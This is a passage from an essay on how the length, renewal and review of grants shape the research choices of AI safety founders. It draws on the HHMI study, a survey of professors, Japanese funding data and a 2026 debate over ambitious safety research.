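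The fourth contract is the closest to a short grant with a renewal decision. Adding the threat of closure cut the share of players who found the best location from 80 to 45 percent, although the reward for finding it was the same. A payment of only $2.50 on closure reversed more than half of that drop. For a safety group, the nearest equivalent to this payment is money for severance and an orderly closure.

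The damage depended on how the experimenters set the target. Ederer and Manso point out that players could reach the profit they needed to continue without experimenting at all. A funder that asks for two papers sets a similar target, because a team can meet it with safe work. A funder that asks whether the team now knows if its idea works gives the safe project less of an advantage.

Players on a fixed wage did worse than players paid a share of later profits. The fixed-wage players lost no pay by exploring, but only 55 percent of them kept careful records, compared with 82 percent of the profit-sharing group. This is a reason for a funder to follow a lenient first review with a strict one, as HHMI does.

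Playing a one-hour game for about $24 is very different from founding an organization. The players also got feedback after every round, which theorists rarely get. Under the contract that paid half of all profits, risk-averse players were less likely to find the best strategy, so founders who have given up secure jobs may be less easily deterred by risk than the average player. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, which was still running in March 2026. The American part leaves out both contracts with a threat of closure.

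### Howard Hughes investigators and federal grantees

The best-known evidence from real research is the HHMI study, which Manso also co-wrote. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 biologists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group. In their preferred estimates, joining HHMI raised a scientist's total output by 39 percent and the number of papers among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI investigators also moved to newer topics and reused fewer of their old keywords.

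The scientists in the programme also produced about 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as evidence that the programme changed how the scientists worked, since if the jury had simply picked future stars, they should not have produced more flops. This argument is weakened by the rise in total output, which was about a quarter on the most comparable estimates, so much of the increase in flops may just come from publishing more.

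The main worry is that the institute, which picks people it expects to do brilliant work, may have chosen scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't rule this out, though adventurous scientists could not simply apply, because universities nominate the candidates. The science blog Nintil calls the effect huge, "perhaps too good to be true". Both Nintil and Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would work beyond a narrow elite.

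HHMI's terms also differ from NIH's in several ways at once, as the next table shows alongside the terms of a Tailwind pre-seed grant.

| | NIH project grant | HHMI appointment | Tailwind pre-seed grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 to 5 years | Usually 5 years | 9 to 18 months |
| What it funds | A defined project | A person | Usually research or planning |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient | Looks at work since the grant |
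| If the funder stops | Money runs out | Two more years of support | Money runs out |

HHMI laboratories also had more money than NIH grantees and did not publish more papers per dollar. The study therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the extra years, the freedom to change direction, the soft landing or the bigger budget.

The study compares grants of three to five years with grants of five years or more. Even the shorter grants were at least twice as long as the longest pre-seed grant, so the study doesn't show how a nine-month grant affects the choice of research. The effect could be much larger at that length, or founders might treat such a short grant as a trial and save their slower idea for the next one.

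HHMI investigators also had less to lose than a founder does, because they had university posts and most could go back to applying for federal grants if the institute dropped them. If a founder's only funder declines to renew, the organization usually closes and the staff lose their jobs.

### What professors would give up for more time

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of a grant's length. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American institutions to imagine receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years. A computer chose the amount and length at random, so professors who imagined long grants did not differ systematically from those who imagined short ones. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five that included faster work and riskier projects.

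Doubling the length of a grant lowered the share of professors who chose faster work by about four percentage points, from an average of 36 percent. That fits the third step of the argument, although a professor who wants to work faster may plan to do the same project sooner rather than switch to an easier one.

Longer grants made only tenured professors, who have permanent jobs, more willing to take risks. Doubling the length of a grant raised the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors face their own reviews too soon for a slightly longer grant to matter.

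It isn't clear which of these groups founders resemble. They have no permanent job, so a longer grant might do little for them. But they also have no tenure committee, and the funder's renewal decision is usually the review that matters most. I expect that going from one year to three would change a founder's plans more than an untenured professor's, but no one has tested this.

In a second exercise, the professors said how much money they would give up for a longer grant. On average, an extra year was worth only about $50,000, on grants that averaged nearly $800,000. Myers and Tham sum up these answers in a number, γ, which measures how much weight a researcher puts on money as opposed to time, and estimate it at about 0.77. A researcher is then equally happy with a grant of *A*₁ over *D*₁ years and a longer one of *A*₂ over *D*₂ years if

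*A*₂ = *A*₁ × (*D*₁ ÷ *D*₂)^((1 − γ) ÷ γ)

If this formula also holds for grants shorter than those in the survey, a professor would accept about $486,000 over two years in place of $600,000 over one. The example team couldn't make that trade and keep its staff, because after the sponsor's fee, $486,000 would cover almost 23 months of the founder's pay and no one else's. Professors can give little weight to a grant's length because their universities pay most of their salaries. In the survey, people who were more averse to risk or found it harder to raise funds elsewhere valued time more relative to money, and new founders find fundraising harder than most people do.

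All the effects on strategy were small. Changing a real grant's length or size by 15 to 30 percent would move the share choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The survey used hypothetical grants, and only about 3 percent of the professors emailed completed it, although the respondents looked much like the rest. But first grants in AI safety range from nine months to three years, a difference of far more than 30 percent.

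Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's terms affect who applies more than they affect what recipients do. This is probably the survey's most useful idea for AI safety. Someone whose theory would take five years to develop may see an 18-month limit and stay at a university. The funder will never see an application from that person, and the founders it does fund may truthfully report that nobody pushed them into quick projects.

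### Competition and unknown researchers

Professors in Japan could use block funding, which their universities gave them without a project application, or compete for grants. In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) compared the two by surveying the professors behind 1,399 papers from 2001 to 2006 about who had paid for the work. They scored each paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of cited journals was.

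Papers from projects with competitive funding were more novel on average than papers from block-funded projects, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, although the researchers had expected competition to produce more conventional research. Assistant professors' competitively funded papers were less novel than their block-funded ones by about the same amount. Women's competitively funded papers were also less novel, but only 5 percent of the papers had a woman as the responding author, and this result weakened when the researchers defined competitive funding differently.

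Wang and colleagues compared projects that had gone to plan with those that had changed course, to see whether reviewers picked safe projects from junior researchers or the grants made junior researchers more cautious. The penalty for assistant professors appeared in both groups and was much larger where plans had changed. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that both effects occur, but acknowledge that the test needs some "perhaps heroic" assumptions.

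These results concern how researchers get money, not how long it lasts. Block funding was only about $25,000 a year for a professor's group, and it went to people who already had jobs. The results for junior researchers are still useful here, because a founder without a reputation also has to persuade sceptical strangers, and may offer them a safer plan than the one the founder believes in. A well-known founder such as Geoffrey Irving can propose bets that might all fail and still raise $160 million.

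### The 2026 argument over ambition

In May 2026 AI safety researchers argued publicly over whether their field discourages ambitious research. The researcher Dan Braun wanted the typical colleague to take on much more ambitious problems, and said that both jobs and funding were biased against doing so. Braun thought funding was biased because ambitious proposals rarely have good short-term milestones, which makes them very hard to evaluate. Braun left open whether grantmakers could easily fix this, and suspected that most research fields have the same problem.

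Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed with Braun about jobs, because many of them are at AI companies that steer people toward the company's current priorities. A start-up's customers can have a similar influence. But he disagreed about funding. He said that Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI and was one of Braun's examples, did have funding, and that he couldn't think of ambitious directions he wished the field encouraged more. Redwood is a major Coefficient Giving grantee, so Shlegeris has direct experience of the funding system. Braun replied that all the directions on his list had some funding, but that Byrnes could probably earn more than ten times as much doing less ambitious work at an AI company.

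Much of the disagreement was about which research is worth doing. Braun's examples included deep learning theory, which tries to explain mathematically why neural networks learn what they do, and agent foundations, which studies what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Shlegeris was glad that people had tried agent foundations but was not keen to see more work in either field. If he is right, funders have good reason to turn these proposals down.

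A Coefficient Giving grantmaker said that over the previous year Coefficient had made about $40 million of grants for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. The recipients knew the field's literature well and wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. The grantmaker said the total put a rough upper limit on how strong the bias could be but did not settle the question. Coefficient wanted to fund more such work.

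The $40 million is about 11 percent of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Whether that is a lot depends on how many good proposals there were, and nobody gave a count of rejections. The figure also leaves out founders who never applied. Since then, Coefficient has announced the $160 million for Resolution, four times that total, which makes a general reluctance to fund ambitious work less plausible. Resolution's founders were already well known, though, so its grant is weaker evidence of how an unknown theorist would fare.

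Other participants thought the shortage was of people able to judge proposals. One guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate the more obscure proposals, and that they tend to have strong views and favourite research directions. The ten or twenty best judges are also the people one would most want doing the research. Another participant replied that leading interpretability researchers get far fewer requests to assess proposals than they could handle, which would make part of the problem easy to fix.

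Some people also doubted the value of ambition. Ambitious research needs experience, and the people with the boldest programmes often have little. One person warned that trying to be ambitious can make work worse, because it leads researchers to drop interesting questions that they can't yet see how to scale up.

### The length of a grant and the taste of the judge

Critics of short grants often attribute research choices to the deadline when those choices are a response to whoever will evaluate the work. The two causes need different remedies, and a funder can easily address the wrong one.

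| | Judge can follow the research | Judge mainly counts papers |
|---|---|---|
| One-year grant | A partial result can win renewal, but the team spends months applying | The slow project ends |
| Three-year grant | The team has time to fail and try again | The slow project ends in year three |

Even a short grant can be workable if the person judging the research understands it. Otherwise, a longer grant only postpones the problem. The Alignment Research Center, whose work Shlegeris named as ambitious research he was glad to see, started on $265,000 and then received a two-year grant. Its founder, Paul Christiano, was already well known to its funders, which probably helped more than the length of either grant.

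The evidence doesn't show whether the length of funding or the selection process affects the choice of research more. HHMI changed both, giving its investigators more years and a panel of elite scientists to judge them. Myers and Tham varied only length and money and found small effects, but they asked people who already had jobs. Wang and colleagues found that the selection process can count against novel ideas from junior researchers. For unknown founders, I suspect who judges the application matters more the first time they apply, and the deadline matters more at renewal.

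Longer grants also save the judges' time. Sixty teams with one-year grants need 60 renewal decisions a year, while with three-year grants they need 20. If only a few dozen people can judge theoretical work, fewer renewals would leave them more time to read first proposals from people they have never heard of. The drawback is that a mistaken grant runs for three years unless the funder keeps the right to stop it.

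### Fast AI progress and long projects

Fast AI progress gives funders a reason to prefer short projects. A safety method is worth little if it arrives after the systems it was meant for, and a long plan can become pointless before it is finished. ARIA cancelled its £18 million nonprofit after deciding that this had happened. Suppose a project has a 15 percent chance each year of becoming pointless. A one-year project then has an 85 percent chance of finishing in time and a five-year project has a 44 percent chance, so the longer project has to be nearly twice as valuable to be the better choice.

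This is a good reason to choose quicker research, and a founder who acts on it isn't giving in to a funder. But outsiders can't tell that founder from one who is worried about renewal, so anyone who counts quick projects as evidence of harm from short grants will count both.

AI assistance has the opposite effect, because it can speed up slow research. If it halved the time for both projects, the one-year project would have a 92 percent chance of finishing in time and the five-year project 67 percent. The longer project would then need to be only about 1.4 times as valuable to be the better choice. In the earlier example of a known and a new method, the new method was worth trying only with more than three years of guaranteed funding. If everything took half as long, the threshold would be 18 months, which is also the longest a pre-seed grant can last.

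Hiring and renewal don't speed up in the same way. The example team would still lose three months to recruitment and five to the application, even if its four months of research produced as much as eight months used to. As research gets faster, a team loses more of it when a funder takes five months to decide.

AI systems are now very good at proving a precisely worded statement, so they should help most with the mathematical work in Coefficient's $40 million. They may help less with deciding what to prove. A team could spend a year trying to define deception precisely and have only a page of rejected definitions to show for it. Few funders could tell from that page whether the year had gone well.

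A long grant can fund a series of short projects. A team with three years of money and a broad purpose could test six ideas for six months each and drop the ones that AI progress had made obsolete. It could adapt to new developments more easily than a team with a one-year grant for a single method, which might have to ask permission to change course while reapplying for funding. The case against long projects therefore applies mainly to detailed multi-year plans, which some focused research organizations have stopped writing.
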